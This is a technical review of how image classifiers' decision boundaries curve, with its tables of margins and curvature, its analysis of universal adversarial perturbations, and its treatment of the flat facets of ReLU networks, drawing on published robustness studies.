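| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The median margin is slightly above 0.1 for the naturally trained network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one, so it grew by a factor of between two and ten. At a sideways distance of one margin, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by κr/2 margins, where κ is the curvature and r is the margin. If the margin grew fivefold, the curvature would have to fall by more than a factor of five for the boundary to be flatter by this measure. Paiton and colleagues don't report κr, so their results establish that adversarial training lowers the curvature but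 not that it lowers κr.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the experiments on 500 MNIST images. Overall curvature was lower than on CIFAR-10, but the margins were much longer. The adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, with higher curvature within adversarial subspaces than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. They trained the MNIST networks from five random starting points and found little variation between them, so they used a single training run for each CIFAR-10 network.

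### The boundary is close in many directions

A flat boundary is close to an image in only a few mutually perpendicular directions. If the boundary were a single plane, any direction perpendicular to the shortest path to it would run parallel to the plane and never reach it. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundary planes around an image, one for each rival class. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a search that repeatedly looked for the nearest boundary, each time in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, would find at most nine directions that reach a boundary.

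For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions that lead to the decision boundary. In the naturally trained ResNet-50, the boundary in the tenth direction was within a distance of 0.25 for 89 of the images. If the search found the nearest boundary point at each step, nine flat planes, one for each other class, can't produce a tenth crossing, so the boundary must bend or fold within a few margins of the image.

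Search errors could produce the same result even if the boundary were flat. If the first direction were tilted away from the normal, later directions could still have a component along the normal and reach the same plane. Ten perpendicular directions can all reach one plane at √10 (about 3.2) times the true margin. The search would then have overestimated the margin by that factor, which is unlikely because Paiton and colleagues report that their initial distances agree with earlier estimates.

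They also tested directions between those they had found. In subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, they drew 100 random directions per image and used bisection to find the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. The boundary was occasionally much farther away between two of the original directions. Distances varied less within the subspaces of the adversarially trained network.

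For one image in a 50-dimensional subspace of the naturally trained network, the average distance was 0.0933, about the size of a typical margin. Repeating the sampling ten times changed this average by less than 1%. If the boundary were a single plane, half of the random directions would lead away from it, and the distance to it along a typical direction among the rest would be about ten times the margin.

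These averages omit directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted range of pixel values. The omitted distances are probably longer than the rest, so the true growth with dimension may be faster than the published curves show. The problem was worse on MNIST. For the naturally trained network, the boundary was out of range 90% of the time in six-dimensional subspaces, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

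Some of the nearby surfaces belong to different rival classes. Paiton and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied the labels were in the first 50 directions. Entropy is higher when the labels are spread more evenly over more classes. In the naturally trained ResNet-50, it ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks. If they used natural logarithms, that corresponds to an even spread over about three to six classes. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and for six in WideResNet-70-16. But there are only nine rival classes, so the boundary with at least one of them must be non-planar to account for 50 directions.

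Architecture again made little difference among the naturally trained networks. Among the adversarially trained ones, WideResNet-70-16 had larger distances than ResNet-50, as expected from its higher accuracy on adversarial examples. In both groups, the difference between architectures was much smaller than the difference between natural and adversarial training.

A boundary can be close to an image in many directions without curving around it like a sphere. The walls of a room are close in several directions even though each is flat, and they would still be close if they bulged into the room. The distance results are therefore compatible with curvature that is mostly negative at the measured points.

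### Does the boundary really lean away from images?

Negative curvature means that the rival class's region bulges towards the image. Fawzi and colleagues found that the average curvature had the same sign, which they identify as negative, at 97% of the boundary points for LeNet and 94% for NiN. The tendency towards negative curvature is therefore present at almost every image and isn't caused by a few extreme cases. Paiton and colleagues also found that naturally trained networks tended to have negative mean curvature, both in the full space and in the adversarial subspaces.

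The lean must depend on where images lie in relation to the boundary, because the sign of the curvature changes with the side it is measured from. A piece of boundary that bends away from a dog on one side bends towards a cat on the other, so if every piece were counted once from each side, the average would be exactly zero. For the lean to appear around both dogs and cats, the pieces nearest to dogs must generally be different from the pieces nearest to cats. The choice of measuring point is therefore important.

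Both groups looked for the boundary point nearest to the image. At that point, positive curvature can't exceed 1/r, where r is the distance to the image, but negative curvature has no limit. Paiton and colleagues mention this restriction but don't test whether it contributes to the lean.

With a margin of 0.1 the limit is 10, but choosing the nearest point favours negative curvature even well below that limit. Similarly, if a lamp stands on the floor of a room with a wavy ceiling, the nearest part of the ceiling is more likely to hang down than to arch up, even if the ceiling has equal amounts of both.

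The size of the effect can be calculated for images scattered evenly through space. Take a small patch of boundary with principal curvatures κ₁, κ₂ and so on, and move every point on it a distance r along the normal towards the image's side. The area of the patch changes by the factor

(1 − rκ₁)(1 − rκ₂) … (1 − rκ_(d−1)).

Inside a sphere of radius R, for example, each factor is 1 − r/R, because shifting the surface inward by r gives a sphere of radius R − r. If no other part of the boundary is closer, the shifted patch contains all the positions at distance r whose nearest boundary point lies on the original patch. The product therefore gives the patch's relative chance of being selected. It reaches zero when any curvature reaches 1/r.

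Suppose half of a boundary has curvature 1 in ten directions, the other half has curvature −1 in ten directions, and every other direction is flat. At a distance of 0.1, the weight is 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) for the positively curved half and 1.1¹⁰ (about 2.59) for the negatively curved half. The negatively curved half would be selected about 7.4 times as often, even though the boundary has equal amounts of positive and negative curvature and its curvature is only a tenth of the limit.

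Real photographs are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images, and training shapes the boundary around them. The calculation therefore establishes the direction of the bias but not its size for a trained network. Training could also give the boundary a real tendency to curve one way, for example if the rival class's region protruded between training images.

Fawzi and colleagues argued that the lean isn't an artefact of the experimental setting because it appeared with different images, networks and datasets. This makes it unlikely that the lean is an accident of one network or dataset, but it could still come from selection. They always aimed to measure at the nearest boundary point, so any bias from that choice would recur every time.

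Their results for adversarially altered images don't settle the question either. The average curvature had the opposite sign near 96% of altered images for LeNet and 93% for NiN. But an adversarial example made by a minimal change lies just across the boundary from its original, so the two usually have almost the same nearest boundary point, and measuring the curvature there from the other side reverses its sign.

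At boundary points between two test images, the sign of the curvature depends on which image is the reference, and either could be. The average over random pairs should therefore be close to zero whatever the shape of the boundary, so it can't serve as a comparison without this bias.

A better test would start from random points in input space, find their nearest boundary points, and keep those with the same margins as the real images. Selection would affect both sets, so a stronger lean toward negative curvature near real images would suggest that the images or the training contributed to it. Plotting the largest positive value of κr for each image would also help. If many values were just below 1, the limit would be directly excluding larger positive values. Neither group reports such a test.

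### Nearly straight paths on ImageNet

Evidence over longer distances comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether each label occupies one connected region or many separate ones. They took two images with the same predicted label and checked the straight line between them. If any sampled point on the line had a different label, they took the midpoint and, if necessary, made the smallest change that gave it the original label. They repeated this on both halves until every sampled point on the path had that label. The samples were spaced at about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the original images.

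Fawzi and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs of endpoints in each of three situations. In the first, both endpoints were ordinary validation images. In the second, one endpoint was an image from another class, and in the third, one was random noise. These were slightly altered so that the network gave them the required label. The main experiments used a network called CaffeNet, and three others, including the 152-layer ResNet-152, gave similar results. The search always found a path. On average, the paths had ten intermediate points and were 0.01% longer than the straight line. A path of that length can stray from the line by at most 0.7% of the distance between its endpoints. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that sampling points along a path can't prove that the path stays inside the region between those points.

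A nearly straight path inside a region is weak evidence that the region's boundary is flat. The method repairs each wrongly labelled midpoint with a small targeted change, and such changes are known to work on almost any image, so the path can be nearly straight just because the network's labels are easy to change. The same method also connects a photograph of a puma to a noise pattern labelled "puma", which supports this interpretation.

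The experiments on mixtures of images give more evidence about flatness. In a linear classifier, each region is bounded by planes and is convex, so every weighted average of images from a region also belongs to it. In the ImageNet networks, random mixtures of two images with the same label kept that label only about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually lost it. The straight line between one pair of images crossed four other regions. The boundary is therefore not flat over the distances between photographs, even if it is nearly flat over a margin.

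Non-convexity is also consistent with negative curvature near images, since a class's region can't be convex where another class's region bulges into it. But the mixtures are far from any photograph, so they don't confirm that curvature tends to be negative at the boundary point nearest an image.

The evidence about curvature on ImageNet is only indirect. Fawzi and colleagues inferred that the curvature leans negative from the success of a detector that uses the average curvature, which they estimated at the image rather than on the boundary. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no full spectrum of principal curvatures for any ImageNet network. Apart from the work of Paiton and colleagues, it found no replication of the CIFAR-10 spectrum from 2025 or 2026. A full spectrum takes far more computation at the usual ImageNet image size than on CIFAR-10.

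### Reports of high curvature at the boundary

*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (Kaufman and Azencot, 2023) reports that Kaul and Lall (2019) found high curvature in "transition regions" around the decision boundary, and contrasts this with the mostly flat boundary found by Fawzi and colleagues. The two results concern different quantities, so both can be true.

Kaul and Lall calculated Riemann and Ricci curvature, which describe how distances behave within a space. Principal curvatures describe how a surface bends inside a larger space. For example, rolling a flat sheet of paper into a cylinder of radius R doesn't change any distance measured along the paper, so its Riemann curvature remains zero, but one of its principal curvatures becomes 1/R.

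Kaul and Lall's calculation relates transformations of the input to the network's softmax values (class scores converted into probabilities). *Learning Discretized Neural Networks under Ricci Flow* (2023), which adapts their method, uses shifts and rotations of the picture as coordinates and replaces derivatives with differences between slightly altered pictures. If Kaul and Lall did the same, they examined a handful of ways to transform a picture rather than the thousands of tangent directions along the boundary.

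Softmax values can change sharply near a perfectly flat boundary. In logistic regression, for example, the second derivative of the probability is largest a short distance to either side of the boundary, where F is about ±1.3. High curvature in a quantity calculated from these probabilities would therefore not show that the boundary bends.

*Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves a related result about how strongly a network stretches small differences between inputs, for classes whose examples follow Gaussian distributions. The stretching of the score peaks at the decision boundary under one training objective but is the same everywhere under cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Both objectives produce the same boundary, so a map of the network's sensitivity isn't enough to determine the boundary's shape.

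Kaufman and Azencot measured the curvature of the surface that images form as they pass through a network's layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average absolute curvature of this surface rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. The increase reflects how the network rearranges images internally, and the decision boundary in input space could still be flat or curved.

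## Curved directions shared by many images

The boundary curves strongly in only a few directions, and these are largely the same across CIFAR-10 photographs. A network's labels are more sensitive to changes along these directions than along others. It is harder to show that the curvature causes this sensitivity, because the normals to the boundary near different images also lie partly in these directions.

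### From 100 training images to 1,000 unseen ones

Fawzi and colleagues also looked for shared directions in the study that produced the curvature spectrum. They took 100 random training images, computed the most strongly curved principal directions at the boundary point nearest each image, and merged these directions into one matrix. Singular value decomposition then gave a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the collection each one accounts for, so directions that recur at many images come near the top.

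They tested the list on LeNet, at boundary points near 1,000 validation images not used to make it. At each point, they divided the absolute curvature along a listed direction by the average absolute curvature along random directions. Directions near the top of the list had average ratios well above 1, so 100 images were enough to find directions along which the boundary near other images curves more than it does along random directions. Displayed as pictures, the top directions look like small patches of stripes.

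The ratio ignores the sign of the curvature. A direction along which the boundary bends towards half of the images and away from the other half would score as high as one along which it always bends the same way. This matters for the theory of universal perturbations below, which requires the images to share the sign of the curvature as well as the direction.

### Where adversarial changes lie

Fawzi and colleagues then took the first 200 directions as a subspace, S, and measured what share of the length of various changes falls inside it. The table gives the averages that Fawzi and colleagues report for both networks:

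| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The figure for random noise matches chance, which predicts √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.255. The gradient of the image, which is roughly how a picture changes when it shifts slightly, also stays close to chance, while adversarial changes are well above it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the shares of length inside and outside S add up to 1, so a share of 0.64 inside leaves 0.77 outside. The larger part of a typical adversarial change therefore still lies outside the shared subspace.

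Adversarial changes overlap with curved directions, even though the shortest adversarial change runs along the normal, which is perpendicular to every tangent direction at that boundary point. The overlap must therefore come from directions in which the boundary curves near other images. Moving along a curved direction turns the normal towards or away from that direction, so normals at different places on a curved boundary differ mainly in their components along the curved directions. This makes shared curvature hard to separate from related normals.

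The same difficulty affects the noise experiment. Fawzi and colleagues added noise to LeNet's validation images, either entirely inside S or entirely outside it, at lengths up to about a third of a typical image's. Noise inside S changed far more labels. They concluded that the network is vulnerable to changes within S and that training has made it insensitive to changes outside S.

A flat boundary could produce a similar contrast. Suppose the boundary near every image were a plane whose unit normal had a projection of length 0.64 onto S. Noise of length L spread evenly over the 200 directions inside S would typically have a component of 0.045L along the normal, compared with 0.014L for noise spread evenly over the other 2,872 directions. Even without curvature, the noise inside S would move an image about three times as far towards the boundary. The experiment shows that S contains sensitive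 directions, but not that they are sensitive because the boundary curves along them.

### Two models of universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the labels of most images it is added to. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) calculated how long a universal perturbation has to be under two models of the boundary. (The 2018 conference version is titled *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*.) They set every image's margin to 1, so their lengths are multiples of the margin.

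In the flat model, a change v succeeds when its component along the normal is at least the margin. Success means that either v or −v changes the label, because a vector that pushes one class across a plane pushes the class on the other side away from it. Suppose the normals near almost all images have at least a share 1 − ξ of their length in some subspace of m dimensions. The theorem then guarantees a vector that succeeds on at least a share 1 − δ of images, with a length of at most

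√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The proof draws v at random from the subspace. The component of v along any one normal is typically the length of v divided by √m, so a length of about √m times the margin is enough for many images. If random vectors work for a given share of images on average, at least one vector must work for at least that share.

For a linear classifier with ten classes, the normals span nine dimensions. With δ = 0.2, the guaranteed length is about 25 margins. If the normals instead had 0.64 of their length in a 200-dimensional subspace, as LeNet's adversarial changes do on average, the formula would give 182 margins. That is too long to explain universal perturbations, because random noise needs only about 55 margins (√3,072) to cross a plane. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that the flat model can't explain how short universal perturbations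 are, because the normals of deep networks spread over more dimensions than there are classes.

The curved model uses sideways moves, which can reach a boundary that bends towards the image but never a flat one. With the earlier example's curvature of 1 and margin of 0.1, a move of 0.447 is enough. The opposite move works equally well, so the theorem can guarantee a single vector without a choice between v and −v. If the boundary bends towards most images along the same directions, one sideways vector can fool the classifier on most of them.

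The theorem assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every image, a random direction meets a curvature condition of strength κ with probability at least 1 − β. It then guarantees a vector that changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, with a length of at most

√(2 log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The second term is the length of the sideways move. The first allows for the chance that a random vector from the subspace also points slightly away from the boundary. This first term shrinks as m grows, whereas the flat model's guarantee gets worse. The formula for the boundary leaves out the usual factor of one half in the second-order term, so κ is half the product of the ordinary curvature and the margin. For a curvature of 1 and a margin of 0.1, κ is 0.05. If κ had this value throughout a 200-dimensional subspace, the guaranteed length with δ = 0.2 would be about 7.5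 margins.

These assumptions are strong. The curvature condition covers every direction in the plane containing the normal and v, so it also restricts how the scores curve along the normal, which isn't part of the boundary's curvature. The quadratic model must hold over the full length of the perturbation, which is several margins long in this example. The inequality sign in the model's definition is printed backwards. Taken literally, it would give the unaltered image a wrong label, but the proof uses the correct inequality.

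Positive curvature along a few shared directions doesn't conflict with the negative average near most images, because the average covers all 3,071 tangent directions.

### Testing one model against the other

To test the curved model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the projected Hessians at the boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the directions with the largest positive eigenvalues. If the boundary curves positively along a direction at some images and negatively at others, those curvatures largely cancel in the average. On 1,000 validation images, LeNet's average curvature within the subspace spanned by the kept directions was clearly positive as long as the subspace had few dimensions. This supports the theorem's main assumption but doesn't fully confirm it, because the average can be positive even if some directions have negative curvature.

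They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which random noise changes the network's labels for most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images. The earlier algorithm for universal perturbations, which adds up adversarial changes to many images, changed a similar share but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors of the same length from a subspace built from the normals changed fewer labels.

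That comparison favours the curved model, but it is somewhat unfair to the flat one because the flat theorem counts an image as fooled if either v or −v works, while the test tried one vector at a time. A single vector can fool a linear classifier on at most half of the images when there are two balanced classes, but on up to 90% when there are ten, because a long enough vector sends every image to the class whose score it raises most. The evidence for curvature is therefore that such short vectors achieved a high fooling rate, since the rate alone doesn't rule out a flat boundary.

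Slices through the boundary support the same conclusion. The earlier algorithm for universal perturbations uses no information about curvature, yet the perturbations it found lie along directions in which the boundary bends strongly towards the image. This was true of LeNet on CIFAR-10 and CaffeNet on ImageNet, while slices along random directions were much flatter. The directions also transfer between networks to some extent. The subspaces for LeNet and NiN have several directions nearly in common, and the boundary of VGG-16, another ImageNet network, was positively curved along a direction computed from CaffeNet in most of the examples shown.

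A subspace with many such directions contains many different universal perturbations. Pairs of perturbations drawn from LeNet's subspace were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this variety to explain why retraining a network on some universal perturbations gives little protection against others.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, points out that a single image's vulnerability depends on its distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. A curved boundary is therefore not necessarily easier to attack in general. Curvature matters for universal perturbations because it determines the distance to the boundary along directions that aren't normal to it.

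### Both signs of curvature carry class information

The theory of universal perturbations focuses on positive curvature because it brings the boundary closer. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argued that negative curvature matters too, because the sign of the curvature reverses on the other side of the boundary. If positively curved directions push images into a class, negatively curved ones should push images out of it, and flat directions should do neither.

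They tested this on four pairs of networks and datasets, including NiN on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on CIFAR-100. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the boundary with that class, averaged the Hessians there, and took the eigenvectors of the average. They skipped the projection onto the tangent plane to save computation, so the curvatures they report partly reflect how the scores bend along the normal. They estimated the second derivatives of these ReLU networks with finite differences.

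The predictions held. Larger changes along the most positively curved direction for a class moved more and more images into that class, while changes along the most negatively curved direction moved images out of it. Changes along flat directions barely affected the class scores over a wide range of lengths. The class-score curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height, which suggests that the network adds the effect of such a direction to the class score almost independently of the rest of the image. This would also explain why universal perturbations tend to send most images to the same few labels.

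Adding a positively curved direction to an image had much the same effect as subtracting it, and either change could make the network classify a deer as a frog. No linear classifier can do this, because its class regions are convex. If it classified both altered images as frogs, it would also classify the original, which lies halfway between them, as a frog. The symmetry is therefore better evidence against a purely flat explanation than the fooling rates are. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry arises because contrast often reverses in photographs. For example, a bird against a blue sky may be black or white. Digits in MNIST always have the same contrast, so networks trained on them may not show the symmetry.

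Next, Jetley and colleagues kept only each image's components along chosen directions and measured the networks' accuracy on the result. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions was often enough for the networks to reach most of their final accuracy, while the same number of the flattest directions gave much less. Positively and negatively curved directions worked about equally well. Training and test accuracy were nearly the same along the most curved directions, so they reject the idea that overfitting makes these directions vulnerable.

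They got very similar results without second derivatives by applying singular value decomposition to a collection of DeepFool perturbations. These perturbations approximate the normals, so the result supports the view that shared normals and shared curvature identify much the same directions. Attacks confined to a subspace also needed only short changes when the subspace preserved recognisable objects, and much longer ones when it did not. That fits poorly with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that differences between photographs have unusually small shares in their curved subspace. But the share may mislead, because if two photographs are 10 apart, a share of 0.10 is still a component of length 1, ten times a typical margin.

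### What it costs to remove them

If a network relies on the vulnerable directions to recognise objects, removing them should reduce its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with AlexNet, which takes images 227 pixels wide. They shrank each picture and enlarged it again before the network saw it, which removes fine detail. They did the same to adversarial versions made with DeepFool for the original network, and then repeated the test with longer perturbations. The fooling rate is the percentage of pictures whose predicted label changed:

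| Width after shrinking | Accuracy (%) | Fooling rate, original length (%) | Twice the length (%) | Five times (%) | Ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 32.75 | 77.25 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 35.55 | 58.35 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 120 | 51.75 | 36.15 | 49.80 | 82.95 | 92.90 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 41.65 | 49.25 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

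Shrinking the images to 200 pixels cuts the fooling rate by two thirds and lowers accuracy by two points, but doubling the length of the perturbation brings the rate back to 77%. Even at ten times their original length, the perturbations are only about 2% as long as the images. Some of the label changes at the original length may come from the shrinking itself, because the fooling rate rises as the images get smaller, even though more shrinking removes more of the perturbation.

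The attacker in this table doesn't adapt to the shrinking. Jetley and colleagues also confined DeepFool to the directions that remain after it, and the attack was as effective as before. They conclude that suppressing a network's response to the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy. The experiment supports this for a network already trained, but it doesn't show that a network trained differently would have to rely on the same directions.

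### Shared subspaces in work from 2024 to 2026

Recent papers mostly treat shared adversarial directions as established and study how large the subspaces are or where they come from. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024) summarises earlier evidence that adversarial changes lie in subspaces much smaller than the space of images. Paiton and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on combining universal directions, *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* and *Linear modeling of the adversarial noise space*, as support for large adversarial subspaces. In their own experiments, they found 50 directions for each image separately, which doesn't establish that different images share them.

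*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) gives an explanation that doesn't mention curvature. It describes an attack based on "neural collapse", the tendency of a network's internal responses to images of the same class to converge on their average. If the responses to different images are nearly the same, one change can move many of them at once. The paper also reports that universal perturbations transfer between networks and datasets better than perturbations made for single images, as one would expect if networks share the directions.

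*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) studies the opposite kind of subspace, made up of "harmless" changes, which leave the output of a linear layer unchanged. In the first layer of a network, this subspace is the same for every image. Harmless directions resemble the flat directions of Jetley and colleagues, but the property is stricter. A boundary can be flat along a direction near one image while its normal near another image has a component along that direction, whereas a harmless change in the first layer has no effect for any image, however large the change is.

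Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the directions that a network ignores. They study the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. This set has far more dimensions than the corresponding set for people. These sets fill so much of the input space that every image is close to some member of every class. They predict that networks with lower-dimensional sets will be more robust.

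This is compatible with an account based on a few curved directions. If a network's output depended on only 200 directions of a CIFAR-10 image and not on the other 2,872, the images it confidently classified as frogs would form a set of at least 2,872 dimensions, and most of those images would look nothing like a frog to a person.

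## Flat pieces in ReLU networks: how many, how large, how sharply joined

The flat facets of a ReLU network's decision boundary can together approximate a plane or a sphere. The overall shape depends on how far apart the creases between facets are, how sharply the boundary turns at each crease, and whether the turns add up or cancel. Paiton and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work.

### Where the facets come from

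A ReLU unit is on when its pre-activation, the total that reaches it, is positive. As long as no unit switches, the logit difference is F(x) = a·x + b, where the vector a and the constant b depend on which units are on. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the images with the same on/off pattern form a convex region. The facet in that region is the part of the plane a·x + b = 0 inside it. Neighbouring patterns occasionally produce the same linear function, but for typical weights there are about as many patterns as linear regions.

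Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, describe how these regions form layer by layer. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a plane through the whole space of images. Within each region, a second-layer unit also switches along a plane, but the plane changes direction between regions because different first-layer units are on. Each later layer subdivides the regions in the same way. F acts like a final unit that switches along the decision boundary. Because F is continuous, a facet that reaches the wall of its region continues on the other side, usually at a slightly different angle.

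The same argument covers any network built from piecewise linear steps. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) includes among these steps leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them), absolute values and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in a small window). The argument also holds for networks with convolutions and skip connections. A softmax at the end doesn't change the decision boundary, because it preserves the order of the scores, including ties.

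The argument fails for GELU, a smooth activation function that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It also fails for attention, the central operation of transformers, because attention multiplies values computed from the image by weights that also depend on the image. Vision transformers usually contain both, so their boundaries have no flat facets and the ordinary curvature formula applies to them directly.

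### The turn at a single crease

Suppose the boundary passes from a region where one unit is off into a region where it is on, and no other unit switches. Let g be the gradient of F on the first side, u the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the image, and v the rate at which F changes with the unit's output. Switching the unit on adds v times its pre-activation to F, so the new gradient is

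g′ = g + vu.

Now split u into a component uₙ along g and a perpendicular part of length uₜ. As long as the denominator is positive, the boundary turns by an angle θ with

tan θ = |v|uₜ / (|g| + vuₙ).

For a unit that contributes little to F, θ is close to |v|uₜ/|g| radians.

For example, the boundary of F(x, y) = x + 0.1·ReLU(y) has two flat pieces. Where y is negative, it is the line x = 0, with normal (1, 0). Where y is positive, it is the line x = −0.1y, with normal (1, 0.1). The tangent of the angle between the normals is 0.1, so the boundary turns by 5.7 degrees where the pieces meet. An image of the correct class lies on the right, where F is positive, so the boundary turns away from the image, as a smooth boundary with negative curvature would. Changing the weight v from 0.1 to −0.1 makes it turn towards the image by the same angle. In general, the sign of v determines the direction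 of the turn.

Balestriero and colleagues give the angle as cos θ = |a·a′|/(|a||a′|), where a and a′ are the gradients in the two regions. This agrees with the formula above for turns under 90 degrees, but because of the absolute value, it gives 80 degrees for a turn of 100. They point out that the angle does not depend on the constants b and b′ or change when the scores are multiplied by a factor. The constants still affect the shape of the boundary, because they help determine where the creases lie.

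For a network with one hidden layer whose weight vectors are perpendicular, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the boundary turns more sharply where few units are on. If k units are on and each contributes equally to the gradient, switching on one more turns the boundary by an angle θ, where tan θ = 1/√k. That is 45 degrees for k = 1, 5.7 degrees for k = 100 and 0.57 degrees for k = 10,000. Their printed formula omits the squares and the square root, so it would give 60 degrees for k = 1, but the conclusion still holds. Trained weight vectors are generally not perpendicular, so these angles only illustrate the trend.

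### Whether the turns add up

If a boundary turns 100 times by 0.1 degrees, always in the same direction, it turns by 10 degrees in total. If each turn is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel and the typical total is 0.1 × √100, or 1 degree. Other divisions of the same 10 degrees give:

| Number of turns | Size of each | Total, all one way | Typical total, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
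| 10 | 1° | 10° | 3.2° |
| 100 | 0.1° | 10° | 1° |
| 10,000 | 0.001° | 10° | 0.1° |

The number of facets is therefore a poor measure of curvature. Suppose the 100 turns in the middle row are evenly spaced over a distance of 0.1, about one CIFAR-10 margin. If they all go in the same direction, the average curvature is 1.7 and the boundary ends up 0.0087 from its original plane, or 9% of the margin. If each turn's direction is random, the boundary typically ends up about 1% of the margin away.

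The signs of v determine which case applies. Consider a path along the boundary in direction s. Crossing a crease adds vu to the gradient if the unit switches on and subtracts vu if it switches off. A unit switches on only if u·s is positive and off only if it is negative, so in both cases the component of the gradient along s changes by v|u·s|. If |g| stays roughly constant, the average curvature over a path of length L is

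−(sum of v|u·s| over all creases crossed) / (|g|L).

In a network with random weights, v is positive about as often as negative, so the terms largely cancel. In a trained network, the boundary can curve strongly in a direction because the creases along it are sharp or because most of them turn the boundary the same way. The finite-step method described earlier adds up these terms without a list of the facets.

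### Typical and worst-case numbers of regions

Early theory focused on the largest number of regions a network could have. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, and in some special networks the number of regions grows almost exponentially. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, discuss one by Telgarsky that needs only 3n + 4 units to compute a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth. Such networks are fragile, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants removed much of the sawtooth.

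Hanin and Rolnick prove that in networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length and to the number of units, regardless of how the units are arranged in layers. A unit creates a crease each time its pre-activation crosses zero, and a pre-activation with a moderate slope is unlikely to cross zero many times. Training could in principle produce the steep or carefully coordinated slopes needed for many more crossings.

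When fully connected networks were trained on MNIST to accuracies of 95% to 98%, the number of regions along lines through the all-black image and a training digit started close to the number of units. It stayed within a small factor of that number over 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

The theorem on activation patterns extends this to more dimensions. In a two-dimensional slice, it suggests about N²/2 regions for a network with N units, or 4,608 for three layers of 32 units. When Hanin and Rolnick trained such a network to memorise random labels for points in a plane, the number of regions rose, but never by more than a small factor.

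"Surprisingly few" describes low-dimensional slices better than the full space of images. If a network has fewer units than input dimensions, the bound is 2ᴺ, the largest number possible for N units. A single layer of 96 units with typical weights divides the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images into 2⁹⁶ regions, about 8 × 10²⁸. Consistent with this, Balestriero and colleagues never found two images from a dataset in the same region of a network of standard size, before, during or after training.

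### Exact slices along lines and planes

Because the regions have flat walls, a program can find every crease along a chosen line without sampling. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, do this with the ExactLine algorithm. They illustrate it with a toy loan-approval network whose inputs are age and income. Along the line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000, one unit's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and another's falls from 4 to −2. The first reaches zero a third of the way along and the second two thirds, so the line has three linear pieces. For a deeper network, the algorithm repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece. It often takes only seconds for networks with over 60,000 units.

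SplineCam does the same for a two-dimensional slice:

1. It takes a polygon in the slice and draws the line along which each first-layer unit switches.
2. It finds where the lines cross and traces the cells they enclose.
3. Within each cell, it works out the network's linear function up to that layer, draws the switching lines of the next layer, and repeats.
4. After the last layer, it draws the line F = 0 in each cell that contains one. Joined together, these segments are the decision boundary in the slice.

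Humayun and colleagues report finding 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 units. For VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 regions took about seven minutes. They replaced a max-pooling layer in their VGG networks for convenience, so those slices come from slightly modified networks.

In one slice through MNIST, a fully connected network had 318 regions and a convolutional network with fewer parameters had 8,814. The fully connected network's parameter count fits three layers of 50 units (N = 150), for which N²/2 predicts 11,250 regions over an infinite plane. The observed number is lower partly because the slice covers only a small window. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at many positions, so it has many more units for the same number of parameters. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does not cover networks with shared weights, although they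 expect similar results for convolutional networks.

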